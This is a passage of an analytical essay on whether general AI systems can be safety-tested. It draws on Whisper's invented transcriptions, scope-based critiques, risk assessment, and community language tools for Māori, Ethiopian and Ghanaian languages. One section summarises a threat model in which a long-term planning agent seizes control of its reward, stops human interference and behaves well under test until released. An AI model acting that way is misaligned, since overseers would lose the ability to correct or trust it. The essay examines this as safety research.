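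Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. The gap remained when the researchers matched the two groups on age, gender, race and other characteristics. Pauses seem to explain much of the gap. On average, 41% of a clip from a speaker with aphasia contained little or no detectable speech, against 15% in the comparison group. In a statistical model that included both factors, the share of silence predicted inventions more clearly than aphasia did. In that model, the odds of an invention were about 2.6 times as high for an entirely silent clip as for one with no silence. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that very old people, non-native speakers and people with other speech impairments face the same problem.

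A 15-minute consultation is about as long as ninety of these clips. If 1.4% of clips produce an invented passage, the consultation's transcript would contain about one on average. The clips come from interviews about fairy tales, though, so the rate in a clinic may be different.

After OpenAI updated Whisper in late November 2023, only 12 of the 187 clips still produced invented text in December, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. Koenecke and colleagues also ran the clips through speech recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. They found no comparable inventions and concluded that the problem was, for the time being, specific to OpenAI. The comparison favours the other recognisers because the researchers had chosen clips on which Whisper failed. Another recogniser might invent text on different clips.

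### Whisper since 2023

Later researchers have mostly tested Whisper on audio without speech, so they can count any text it produces as invented. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, found that the same phrases kept recurring, and built a filter that deletes them from the finished transcript. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of their non-speech inputs, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026).

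On a different set of sounds, the same version produced text 86.88% of the time. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) reduced this to 27.33% by adjusting the numbers inside the encoder, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. This was possible because those numbers differ in a simple, detectable way when Whisper is about to invent something. The gap between 40% and 87% shows how much the rate depends on the choice of sounds, and neither figure applies to a consultation, where people are talking most of the time.

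The fault can also spread. Developers have trained smaller recognisers, including Distil-Whisper and the Japanese Kotoba-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that a defect in Whisper therefore extends to other models. So distilling a general model into a narrow one may not remove its faults.

Whisper also leaves things out. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) reports that Whisper tended to drop hesitations, and that its largest version got 8.6% of words wrong in older people's spontaneous speech. Most readers would prefer a transcript without hesitations, but a clinician assessing someone's mental health might want to know about them.

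### No task, no test

In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, Gebru and Torres contrast systems with specific applications, which engineers can evaluate by standard methods, with undefined systems like AGI, which "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". They don't limit the charge to future machines. Jaiswal (2025), who wrote the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of *The TESCREAL Bundle*, quotes them as saying that the quest for AGI has already produced systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe". The argument runs roughly as follows:

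- A safety test compares what a system does with what it should do under stated conditions.
- Testers learn what it should do from its task.
- If developers offer a system for any task, testers have nothing to compare it with.
- So they cannot establish which uses are safe and which are not.

Testers can still catch a chatbot giving instructions for a bomb. But they don't know what they have failed to test, because nobody has given them a list of what the chatbot is for.

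Gebru took this way of thinking from electronics, where she began her career. In The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she explains that a circuit designer reads a component's datasheet before using it. The datasheet might say the component is suitable for railways but not for life support. She and her colleagues proposed similar datasheets for training data, and she and Mitchell later proposed "model cards" that list the tests a developer has run on a model. By 2022 she doubted that companies would adopt either practice voluntarily if the work took five people instead of one and three years instead of a month. She wanted a law that made companies prove they had done the tests.

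Gebru makes her clearest statement about scope in *Frugal AI* (2026). She describes Whisper as one giant model that does many different things, and explicitly blames this approach for a kind of failure that earlier speech recognisers didn't have. She also says the field's present paradigm is "never going to be safe" because it has no well-defined task. In speech recognition, she says, "we know what the relationship between the input and the output should be", whereas ChatGPT can take any kind of input and produce any kind of output.

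However, her objection to ChatGPT doesn't apply to Whisper. By her own account, speech recognition has a standard, and Whisper fails it whenever it produces a sentence from silent audio. At most, Whisper supports the different claim that general models bring new faults to tasks that specific tools handled without them. *Unsocial Intelligence* cited Gebru and Torres when it cautioned sceptics against assuming a uniform target. AGI, ChatGPT and Whisper all come from the same race to build bigger models, but some are better defined than others.

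### Two safety arguments that sound alike

Some safety writers also hold that developers can't properly test advanced AI. The 2023 forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* makes a very similar argument to Gebru and Torres's. It uses the example of a metal rod, which engineers rate for a certain load over a certain time and temperature range. If the rod bends too far under those conditions, it has failed. A language model has no such ratings. Testers can try to provoke bad behaviour they already know about, but no result would count as passing. The post therefore calls a model unsafe if its developer releases it without first stating its safe uses and checking that it meets a relevant standard.

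Readers objected that a rod is just as strong whether or not anyone has written a standard for it. One pointed out that people can discuss when a grizzly bear is safe, although bears don't come with specifications. Another argued that testers' failed attempts to make GPT-4 do anything dangerous were at least some evidence that this is hard. The author eventually suggested a longer title, to the effect that nobody can claim a system is safe in some respect unless they can say what would make it unsafe in that respect. This is easier to defend because it concerns what people know about a system. To call a system "unscoped and thus unsafe" is to infer danger from ignorance, so the same objection applies.

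*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) addresses a different problem, which arises with "long-term planning agents". Developers design these agents to prefer whichever plan better serves a goal over a long period. Suppose such an agent learns from rewards that people can withhold. If it is capable enough, it could get more reward by taking control of the supply and stopping anyone from interfering. To find out whether it would do this, testers have to give it an opportunity. The agent may succeed if the opportunity is real, and if it notices that the opportunity is fake, it has a strong reason to behave well until its developers release it.

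Cohen told the Center for AI Policy Podcast that tricking agents in this way might work for years and produce hundreds of papers, but that none of those papers would apply to the first agent that recognises a test. He and his co-authors want governments to ban developers from building such agents above a certain level of capability, and to control the resources needed to build them. He would relax the rules once researchers learned how to make the agents safe.

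These testers know exactly what failure would be, because the agent must not escape human control. But they can't tell from its behaviour during the test how it will behave afterwards, and a better specification wouldn't change that. Judging by their criteria, Cohen and colleagues would ban a sufficiently capable agent whose only job was to raise a hospital's income over ten years, even though it could pass every item of the scope test. By contrast, Cohen said on the podcast that "we're in much better shape" with systems that only imitate people, and he set no limit on how many subjects they could cover. Gebru would object to such a system if its developers had given it no particular purpose.

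Whisper has no long-term goal and no reason to behave differently when it is being tested, so Cohen's argument doesn't apply to it. The argument about missing specifications applies only where someone uses Whisper without defining what a good enough transcript would be.

### Khlaaf's operating domains

Heidy Khlaaf accepts that nobody can assess a general model for everything, but she thinks assessors don't need to. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she compares the problem with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for vehicles in general. She proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model.

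She takes the idea of an operating domain from driverless cars and extends it to five categories:

- the application, such as health or finance;
- the people involved, including users, data labelers and the people whose data the system processes;
- the part of the system through which harm might arise, such as its training data or its interface;
- protected characteristics, such as disability or race;
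- assets, such as data and money.

Assessors list what could go wrong for each combination. They score each hazard by how severe and how likely it is, propose ways to reduce the risk, and score the hazard again. In Khlaaf's example, a clinic uses a skin-cancer classifier on a patient with non-white skin, although the training data didn't represent such patients properly. The classifier may miss a cancer, a hazard she rates as critical and probable.

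A hospital could fill in a similar row for Whisper, which Khlaaf doesn't discuss. The hazard would be an invented drug in a patient's notes, the trigger would be a long pause, and the protected characteristic would be a disability that affects speech. The hospital might reduce the risk by cutting silences from the audio before transcription and asking the doctor to check every drug against the recording.

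Khlaaf's method also corrects too simple a reading of the scope test, because she insists that meeting a specification does not make a system safe. A system can do exactly what its makers intended and still hurt people. Koenecke and colleagues mention that prisons use speech recognition to monitor inmates. A perfectly accurate recogniser would pass any test of transcription but might leave the inmates worse off.

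The score is the weak point. Khlaaf acknowledges that nobody yet has a good way to estimate how likely a machine-learning system is to fail, because its designers decide how it learns but not what it learns. A hospital could list silence as a trigger, but without running its own tests it would have little idea how often silence would lead Whisper to invent a drug.

### Testing one use at a time

Following Khlaaf's approach, one could reply to Gebru and Torres that a general model becomes testable as soon as someone picks a use for it. Research on medical transcription is a good test of that claim.

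Engineers usually judge a recogniser by its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. The formula counts every word equally. Behling (2026) points out in *MedWER* that a transcript can be 95% correct and still swap one drug for another. When audio contains no speech, N is zero, so this standard measure is undefined in the situation where Whisper is most likely to invent something.

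Medical researchers have therefore built their own tests. Behling measures errors on a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. *Beyond WER* (2026) tests a complete scribe against a list of physician-checked facts. Whisper transcribes 272 consultations, and a language model turns the transcripts into notes. For *WER is Unaware* (2025), clinicians rated how dangerous different transcription errors were, and the researchers then built an AI judge that classifies the risk about as accurately as people do.

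Such tests can change which recogniser looks best. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) compared recognisers for meetings where hospital staff discuss breast cancer patients. Amazon's medical recogniser made the fewest errors overall. Another recogniser, Parakeet, was more accurate overall than Whisper but recovered only 52% of the important diagnostic and treatment phrases, compared with Whisper's 56%. Adjusting Whisper to make fewer errors in general did not reliably help it get more of the clinical terms right.

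The reply therefore works for transcription. Whisper is a fairly general model, but testers can say in detail where it fails at medical transcription because a recording determines what the transcript should say. To test a medical advice chatbot in the same way, they would first have to settle what counts as good advice for each kind of question, which is the work that Gebru accuses developers of skipping. Timing is also a problem, since doctors were already using Whisper by the time most of these tests appeared. Testing one use at a time protects patients only if it is required before that use begins.

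### Recognisers with one job

Another reply is that narrow systems weren't so safe either. Koenecke and colleagues cite earlier research showing that commercial recognisers were less accurate for speakers of African American English and for people with dysphonia, a voice disorder. Those products had a defined task and a measure of success, but they still served some people badly. A defined task makes a test possible, but someone still has to run it on the right speakers, which is why the scope test also covers users. A recogniser "for English" that its makers have tried out only on newsreaders has a task but no properly specified users.

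Gebru acknowledges that the older systems made mistakes, but she objects that Whisper makes a new kind. Koenecke and colleagues explain why the new kind is worse. A reader who sees "orchestra violence" in a transcript can guess that the speaker said "violins", but has no way to tell that Whisper invented a sentence during a silence.

The clean results from the five rival services fit Gebru's claim that this failure is new, but they don't show that Whisper's range of tasks is the cause. To test this, researchers would need to compare Whisper with a recogniser that had the same design and training methods but only one task. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that Whisper's language modelling and training data cause the failure, and a recogniser for a single language could share both. The training-data explanation does support the ethics writers, because someone choosing recordings for use in clinics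 would have little reason to include video captions that thank the viewer.

One of Gebru's own examples suggests that fluent output can be dangerous even when the system isn't general. In her interview with The Markup, she recalled that a Palestinian man posted "good morning" on Facebook, the site's software translated it as "attack them", and the man was arrested. The translation read smoothly, with no sign of a mistake. Translation is about as well defined as speech recognition, with equally constrained input and output.

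### The model, the product and the use

One reader of the forum post commented that, leaving aside some exotic worries, there are no unsafe models, only unsafe applications of them. The engineering examples on both sides partly support this. The maker of a metal rod doesn't know whether it will be used in a car or a building, and the maker of an electronic component doesn't know which circuit it will be used in. Both sell general-purpose parts with documents that list the conditions the parts can withstand. So these examples support documenting general models more than they support not building them. But another reader noted that a few numbers describe almost everything a rod does. A datasheet that short couldn't describe Whisper, let alone a chatbot.

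Different organizations are also responsible for different items of the scope test. OpenAI chose Whisper's training data and how it generates text. A company that builds a scribe on top of Whisper can limit the languages, remove silences and filter out phrases that Whisper often invents, though the filter may also delete a real "thank you". The hospital decides which patients and doctors will use the scribe and who checks the notes. It can also test the scribe on stroke patients, but it can't change Whisper's training data.

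Whisper as OpenAI distributes it meets the scope test's criteria for the task and for the relation of input to output. It fails those for users and context, and OpenAI did not select its data for medicine. A scribe that a hospital had specified and tested for one clinic could meet every criterion except the one for data. Whisper also passes Karnofsky's and Aguirre's safety tests, since it takes no action and has little autonomy, but neither test covers what has actually gone wrong with it. All of these judgments are inferences.

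Whether anyone can check a transcript for errors also depends on whether the hospital and its supplier keep the audio. Gebru points out that without a saved recording, nobody knows what was originally said. Deleting the recording may protect the patient's privacy, but if an invented drug then appears in the notes, the doctor can check it only against memory.

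## Speech and translation tools for Māori, Ethiopian and Ghanaian languages

In the interview where she criticises Whisper, Gebru also names three organisations that she thinks approach language technology the right way. Te Hiku Media makes tools for Māori, the Indigenous language of New Zealand. Lesan works on Ethiopian languages and Ghana NLP on Ghanaian ones. Their products transcribe speech or translate text, much as Whisper does, so Gebru must mostly admire how people built them and for whom.

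### A radio station's speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media is a tribal radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand. It dates from 1990 and belongs to five tribes, according to a media release on the website of RNZ, the national broadcaster. Its staff have recorded native-speaking elders for decades and wanted transcripts so that more people could use the archive. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, describes the speech recogniser they built to produce the transcripts.

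About 71,000 people, or 1.5% of New Zealand's population, speak Māori fluently, and many more are learning it. The team hopes learners will imitate the oldest native speakers, so it wants the recogniser to work best on those speakers' speech. Few commercial developers would specify this priority.

The first version was trained on nearly 400 hours of speech gathered in a community campaign. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data later grew to about 5,000 hours. One person transcribes each recording and a senior language expert reviews the result. The experts can remove offensive material before training and hold back traditional knowledge that isn't meant for everyone.

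Consent covers later uses too. One agreement described in the RNZ release forbids rebroadcasting or reusing recordings except as agreed. Programmers who connect software to Te Hiku's speech tools must accept a *kaitiakitanga* (stewardship) licence, which bans surveillance, tracking and building Māori datasets. Gebru says an American company once asked to license the data and Te Hiku refused because its work has to serve Māori people first.

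The current model has 120 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), compared with 1,550 million in the largest versions of Whisper. The team trained it from scratch on their own data. It transcribes Māori, New Zealand English, and speech that switches between the two.

To evaluate it, they made their own benchmark, Te Taumata, with 37 speakers. Its most important part features four native speakers born before 1930. The usual alternative is the multilingual benchmark FLEURS. Its Māori portion has 421 different sentences, translated from Wikipedia and read aloud by four people. Duncan and colleagues marked this portion as they would a student's work. They found that two of the readers had poor pronunciation and that the translator had used *taumaha*, which means physically or emotionally heavy, to describe heavy traffic.

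On Te Hiku's own benchmark, its model's word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. But the model got steadily worse on FLEURS as it improved on the elders' speech. Duncan and colleagues take this as further evidence that FLEURS doesn't suit their purpose. It could also mean that the model had become more specialised and lost some of its ability with formal, read-aloud Māori. They openly accept a similar trade-off within Te Taumata, where results improved for the elders but got slightly worse for younger first-language speakers.

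Leoni and colleagues refused to release a new version of their model, even though it had a lower error rate, because it had started to write *whakamua*, "forward", as *haka mua*, which is gibberish (a *haka* is a dance). Many native speakers in the far north pronounce *wh* as *h*, so they say *hakarongo* for *whakarongo*, "to listen", but everyone spells it with *wh*. The team suspected that the model had learned to spell every *h* sound with an *h* from 930 extra hours of English, and they solved the problem by adding about 90 hours of regional Māori and over 500 hours of artificially assembled bilingual speech. They were willing to tolerate another new fault, a confusion between the tense markers *ko* and *kua*, because the resulting sentences were still grammatical.

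The scope test requires an expected relation between input and output, and this is an unusually exact one. An average error rate would have hidden the fault, but the specialists could state the relation because they knew how people in their region speak.

### Lesan and Ghana NLP

Lesan translates Amharic and Tigrinya. Tigrinya has about seven million native speakers, mostly in Ethiopia and Eritrea. Lesan's co-founder Asmelash Teka Hadgu told the MacArthur Foundation that data taken from the web would miss much of the population of Tigray. Lesan therefore pays people there for their knowledge of dialects and collects everyday speech that isn't online. Residents have used the translator to tell the stories of people who lived through the recent war.

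The foundation says Lesan outperforms Google and Microsoft in both languages but gives no scores. It also funds DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, which works with Lesan, so its praise isn't independent. The shortage of data is well documented. *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025) reports that most studies of Tigrinya translation used fewer than 20,000 sentence pairs, and that mistranslations and omissions remain frequent.

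Ghana NLP relies on volunteers and says it has more than 500 contributors. Its best-known product is Khaya, a translation app. In GRACE's *Interview with Dr. Paul Azunre*, Ghana NLP's founder says over 100,000 people have used the app. Younger users tend to want help with local languages, and older users with English. Some medical workers use it when posted to areas whose language they don't speak.

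*GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (Adu Gyamfi, Azunre and colleagues, 2026) describes 41,513 sentence pairs that match English with Twi, Fante, Ewe, Ga or Kusaal. Paid professionals translated the sentences, and the collection covers several dialects of each language. Anyone may use it free for non-commercial research and teaching, but businesses must buy a licence. Google funded the work.

The sources include Wikipedia, *Oliver Twist* and collections of Ghanaian culture. The compilers left out very short sentences and those that begin with a pronoun, which makes the data tidier but less like conversation, where people often say things like "I'm hungry". Te Hiku's interviews with elders are a rather different kind of curated data. In both cases somebody chose the material and can explain the choice, but the material may not resemble the way people talk.

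### Datasheets and model cards

Those explanations need to reach people who weren't there when the compilers made the choices. A datasheet records why someone collected a dataset, what it contains, how they gathered it and which uses suit it. A model card lists the model's intended users and uses, warns about unsuitable uses, and reports the developer's test results, ideally broken down by group. Together, the two documents have a place for every item of the scope test.

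Adu Gyamfi and colleagues use a similar format from Hugging Face. Developers can learn from the documentation, without contacting Ghana NLP, that the Twi collection includes both the Asante and Akuapem dialects and that a commercial product would need a paid licence.

*Whisper Small Maori*, the model card for a small version of Whisper adapted to Māori using FLEURS, reports a word error rate of about 30.5%. Its "Intended uses & limitations" section contains only the words "More information needed". A doctor or broadcaster reading the card would learn how well the model did on FLEURS, but not whether anyone had considered its use in medicine or news.

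Documenting a dataset also doesn't improve it. People reading an accurate datasheet for badly transcribed recordings would only learn that the transcriptions are bad. And a dataset can be documented without being public. Duncan and colleagues describe Te Taumata in detail but keep the recordings private to protect the community's control of them.

### No Language Left Behind

In 2022 Meta released NLLB-200 ("No Language Left Behind"), a single model that translates between 200 languages, and advertised "high-quality results" for 55 African languages. *Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing* (Hadgu, Azunre and Gebru, 2023) examined the data for Amharic, Tigrinya and Afaan Oromo and the translations for Twi. Hadgu and Azunre run organisations that compete with Meta in these languages, so they had the expertise to check its claim and an interest in the result.

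The paper describes two harms. Speakers get poor products that are labelled as good, and local organisations lose support because investors believe that Meta has solved the problem. The paper gives no figures for lost investment. Gebru later said in her interview that potential investors told the small companies to close after Meta's announcement, and that customers told them to come back when they covered more languages. Azunre told GRACE that media companies had asked for as much as $10,000 to report on Ghana NLP's work, but covered Meta's release for free. These accounts come from people with a stake in the matter, though they would also be the first to know about such effects.

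About half of Meta's Amharic sentences came with a web address. Eight websites supplied 1.58 million of those, or 20%. Hadgu and colleagues found no human-written Amharic on any of the eight, and concluded that Meta had collected machine-translated text, such as Turkish news turned into Amharic. A translation system that learns from such text will copy another system's mistakes. The researchers also found sentences in the wrong language, but this was a much smaller problem, affecting only 1% to 3% of each collection.

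Hadgu and colleagues also doubted Meta's test sentences. The sentences mention places and organisations such as Trafalgar Square and Harvard Law School, but hardly any that an Ethiopian would write about. In five Amharic–English pairs, the English matched Google Translate's output word for word, and they suspected that annotators had used the program. Google may instead have trained on the published sentences. Hadgu and colleagues had not yet measured how common such matches were.

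For Twi, they scored translations with BLEU, which compares a machine's translation with a human one:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

Here p1 is the share of words in the machine translation that also appear in the human translation, p2 is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. B lowers the score of translations that are too short. A higher score is better, although a good translation can score badly if it uses different words from the human one.

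| System | English to Twi, everyday | English to Twi, news | Twi to English, everyday | Twi to English, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khaya | 15.2 | 8.47 | 29.7 | 8.30 |
| Google Translate | 15.6 | 8.62 | 28.0 | 18.4 |
| NLLB, "Akan" setting | 1.71 | 6.10 | 6.90 | 10.3 |
| NLLB, "Twi" setting | 8.12 | 7.02 | 2.95 | 8.38 |

Meta's model, NLLB, did very badly on everyday language. Its "Akan" and "Twi" labels were also confused, because they stand for two dialects that are both Akan and both Twi. But Google Translate, also a many-language system from a large company, beat Khaya in three of the four columns. In the fourth, Khaya won by less than two points on sentences from a dataset that Azunre had helped to create. On news in Twi, Google scored more than twice as high as Khaya, and even NLLB scored slightly higher than Khaya.

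Hadgu and colleagues also tested a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB, which they chose because it was about the size of Google's models, although Meta had released larger versions. So the table supports their charge that Meta oversold its model to Twi speakers, but it is weak evidence for their broader statement that tools from large companies are "often provably inferior" to local ones.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

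Newer results depend heavily on whether anyone has adapted the general model to the language. In Ghana, *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health* (Moore, Asare and colleagues, 2026) compared recognisers dedicated to Twi, Dagbani or Ewe with a small version of Gemma 4, Google's open model. The dedicated recognisers got between 54% and 75% of words wrong, and Gemma 4 between 93% and 99%. Moore and colleagues call Gemma's result "directly competitive", which is hard to accept when nearly every word is wrong. However, they did not specify the recordings' language to Gemma, and they used only 50 recordings per test.

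A specialist model with a broader scope can also beat the big multilingual models. *AfriVox-v2* (2026) tested speech recognisers on natural African speech. Sahara-v2 had the lowest average error rate, 23.8%, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Flash and multilingual models with up to seven billion parameters.

Models rank differently after adaptation. *WaxalNet* (2026) reports results for several existing models trained further on recordings in 19 African languages. The largest, from Meta's Omnilingual family, had an average word error rate of 31.5%, against 36.2% to 44.8% for three models small enough to run on local devices, and it was the best of the adapted models in 18 of the 19 languages. The lowest error rate for Amharic was 25% and for Tigrinya 37%, so Ethiopian users would still have many errors to correct.

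The extra training helped some languages much more than others. In Wolaytta, another Ethiopian language, it cut the best error rate by 48.5 percentage points. In Lingala it didn't help. An unadapted Meta model had an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 30.1% for the best adapted model.

CLEAR Global, a nonprofit, reports how much speech an adapted model needs. In Kinyarwanda, Whisper's large version reached an error rate of 10.9% after 100 hours of training speech and 9.8% after 200, while a smaller model needed 500 hours to get below 10%. The smaller model's error rate was still 25% after training on about 140 hours of Kikuyu speech with missing transcripts and inconsistent spelling. Across the project's languages, doubling the data cut errors by roughly a fifth, though CLEAR Global stresses that the figure is only illustrative. The Kikuyu result supports Gebru's belief in careful curation,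 and the Kinyarwanda results show that curated data can work best when combined with a large general model.

Nobody has published a fair comparison of the newest speech recognisers for Māori. ElevenLabs' *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription* reports error rates on FLEURS of 15.6% for the company's own recogniser and 36.5% for Whisper's large version. Te Hiku's 10% comes from a different test, Te Taumata, so it can't be compared with those figures. Keeping Te Taumata private protects the speakers, but it also makes it hard for outside companies to find out, or show, whether their systems are more accurate.

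Translation quality varies by language. *Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 general models on Bible verses in 43 Ghanaian languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average BLEU score, 24.6, but no model did consistently well across the languages. The test left out Khaya, some models may have seen the verses in training, and developers have since released stronger models. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026), human judges gave general models 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 for Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak, but only 1.0 to 2.2 for Fongbe, which has far fewer speakers. *The African Languages Lab* reports that a small model, with one billion parameters, matched or beat Google Translate in several languages, including Twi.

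Search is the clearest recent case of a small system beating models from large companies. Much of what a Twi speaker wants to know is available only in English, so *MargEmbed-Akan* (Annan, Aziz and Moore, 2026) presents a model that takes a question in Twi and finds the English passage that answers it. A correct passage ranked r-th earns 1/log2(r + 1) points, so first place earns one point and third place earns half a point. On a scale of 0 to 100, the model scored 71.5, Google's 66.6 and OpenAI's 53.4. Its lead over Google's was largest on Twi typed without the letters ɛ and ɔ, which ordinary keyboards lack. Annan and colleagues deliberately trained it on such spellings. On English questions, both companies' models scored about two points higher.

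This fits the argument in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2025) that smaller models often suffice for focused tasks. But small dedicated tools are not generally more accurate. Among the cases here, large general models now outperform them in English search, and in most African speech recognition once someone adapts the large models to local recordings. In Hausa translation, the large models' only advantage is that they are already good without local help. They also cover dozens of languages that have no dedicated tool.

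### Borrowed models and borrowed data

Te Hiku trained its recogniser from scratch, but developers adapted several of the other small tools from large models. *Benchmarking Akan ASR Models Across Domain-Specific Datasets* (2025) lists recognisers for Akan, the group of dialects that includes Twi. Developers adapted these from Whisper or from Wav2Vec2, another open speech model, and one started from a version of Whisper with about 1.5 billion parameters.

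Ghana NLP does the same. For their project on adolescent health, Moore and colleagues wanted to adapt Gemma 4 but didn't have enough computing power, so they chose Qwen3-ASR, a smaller open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained it on about 90,000 Bible recordings, the largest good source they could find. Its error rate on young people's health recordings fell from 109% to 65% in Ewe, but only from 107% to 95% in Twi. (The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.) Bible recordings contain little about topics such as contraception. A community organisation can define its task and users precisely and still lack suitable training data.

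Adapting an existing model also weakens a tool's case under the scope test. Ghana NLP can document the recordings it added, but it didn't choose what Qwen3-ASR had already learned. Developers who adapt Whisper don't choose what it has already learned either, and they would have to test their recognisers for invented sentences.

Azunre told GRACE that Meta, in turn, built NLLB partly on Twi datasets that Ghana NLP had released openly. If so, the model he criticised for drawing attention away from local work was built partly on that work. Annan and colleagues then used NLLB to translate their English training questions into Twi, and added 5,000 sentence pairs from Ghana NLP. Their model beats Google's at finding answers for Twi speakers, but it depends on both Meta's translator and Ghanaian volunteers.

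Azunre calls the presence of large companies a "double-edged sword". Google had given Ghana NLP more than $50,000 by the time of the interview, and he welcomed the money, but he objected to investors who offered very little in return for owning everything. Open data lets a student in Cape Coast build a search tool, but it also lets Meta build a rival. Te Hiku's restrictions prevent companies like Meta from doing this, but they also make projects like the student's somewhat harder.

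### Gebru's federation

Gebru proposes a federation to serve the customers who want more languages. Its members would share data and offer their tools through one interface, so a client who needs both Twi and Amharic wouldn't have to deal with two companies. Each member would stay independent and keep to the languages it knows. DAIR's *Huniki Federation* lists Khaya AI, Lesan, Ghana NLP, Algorine, Lelapa and DAIR as participants. According to the MacArthur Foundation, members must source their data ethically.

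They also plan to share computers. Gebru says that a cluster with a one-time cost of $400,000 would replace cloud services costing almost $2 million a year. At those prices, the cluster would pay for itself in under three months. She doesn't break the figures down, so it is unclear whether they include electricity, repairs and staff. The saving also depends on keeping the machines busy. If the members needed them only a tenth of the time and could rent by the hour at the same rate, the cloud would cost about $200,000 a year and the cluster would take about two years to pay for itself.

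From the client's side, the federation could look a lot like the general product it competes with, since one interface would handle many languages and several tasks. It can keep the advantages of scope only if the limits of each tool remain visible. A hospital that sends Ewe recordings through the interface needs to know how well the Ewe recogniser works on medical speech, and an average for all the members' languages won't tell it. (Eric Drexler's proposal to build broad AI services from narrow parts raises a similar problem.)

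### Ownership, consent and fit

The basic transcription and translation tools pass all three tests. They can be inferred to pass Karnofsky's and Aguirre's for the same reasons as Whisper, at least as long as their owners can change or withdraw them. Gebru cites the three organisations as examples of building specific tools for specific contexts, but the item-by-item results under the scope test are inferred. Te Hiku's recogniser does best on that test because its makers specified everything from the speakers to the spelling. The tools adapted from large models pass it except on the data their makers didn't choose.

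Ghana NLP's KasaHealth lets young people ask about subjects such as puberty and contraception by voice, and a language model composes the answer. Moore and colleagues tried it with 50 people in May 2026, and users gave a thumbs-up to all 26 health answers they rated in the app. Those ratings show that users liked the answers, but they don't establish that the answers were medically accurate. KasaHealth has a clear audience and purpose, but its output is much less constrained than a transcript. It therefore passes Karnofsky's test easily but the scope test only in part (again an inference).

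The two tool tests give Te Hiku's recogniser and Whisper the same result, so they can't explain why Gebru prefers Te Hiku's. If a company copied Te Hiku's archive without permission and trained an identical model, Karnofsky's and Aguirre's tests would also give the copy the same result as the original, because it would be no more autonomous or capable. But the difference would matter greatly to Te Hiku. Gebru reports that its people told the American company seeking their data that outsiders had beaten the language out of their grandparents and now wanted to sell it back as a service.

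The copy might pass even the scope test if the test is read as a checklist. The company could write an honest datasheet, name Māori learners as its users and specify the task perfectly. The ethics writers would still object, because they care about who has the right to choose the data and the purpose, as well as whether those choices are documented. An inspector applying their full standard would have to ask the speakers.

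## The Future of Life Institute's plan for AI tools

Anthony Aguirre probably wouldn't object to Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser, but his reasons would have little to do with who owns the recordings. He heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to AGI, and he fears that people will lose control of machines that can do nearly everything humans can. His March 2025 essay, *Keep the Future Human*, proposes that developers build tools instead. The institute published a public declaration in March 2026 and a longer framework, *A Better Path for AI*, that May. By then it was recommending "purpose-built" tools, which sounds much like what Gebru wants.

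### Three properties

Aguirre defines AGI by the combination of high autonomy, generality and capability because he thinks this combination makes people so effective. A machine with all three could replace a worker outright, but a system missing any one of them would still need a person. Without autonomy, it needs someone to decide on the next step. Without generality, it needs someone to do everything outside its task, and without much capability, it needs someone to check its work.

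Aguirre sorts tools by the same properties in "Engineering the future", the chapter of *Keep The Future Human* on what to build in place of AGI. He is least worried about tools that are high in only one. A bot that bids in auctions acts by itself, but it does nothing else and isn't very capable. A small language model can discuss almost any subject, but it makes many mistakes and responds only when asked. AlphaGo plays Go superbly, but it can't do anything else, and people can easily control it. Aguirre also sees great value in passive oracles, which are high in both generality and capability.

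Aguirre himself approves of all four examples. The other verdicts in this table are inferences from Karnofsky's and the ethics writers' criteria.

| Example | High in | Karnofsky's test | Aguirre's test | Scope test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding bot | Autonomy | Fails, because it places the bids | Passes | Can pass |
| Small language model | Generality | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| AlphaGo | Capability | Passes if a person plays its moves | Passes | Can pass |
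| Passive oracle | Generality and capability | Passes | Passes if people keep control | Fails |

Aguirre accepts the small language model because it is weak. Weakness makes no difference to the ethics writers' scope test, since a small model, like a large one, can learn from text that nobody has looked through. The bidding bot isn't a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it acts without asking, but it could pass the scope test, because its makers could easily say which auctions it is for, who will use it and what counts as a good bid.

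Aguirre accepts that tools can do harm. He says a chainsaw isn't safe but, unlike a pet tiger, isn't dangerous by nature. He expects tools to bring scams, deepfakes, lost jobs and manipulation. He also expects organisations to automate things they shouldn't, including tasks that AI does worse, and he would deal with this by applying and extending existing law. Using Whisper in a clinic seems to be an example of automating a task that AI does worse, though this is an inference. If so, the sentences Whisper invents would give him a reason to regulate hospitals, but no reason to prefer a narrower speech recogniser.

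### Where two properties meet

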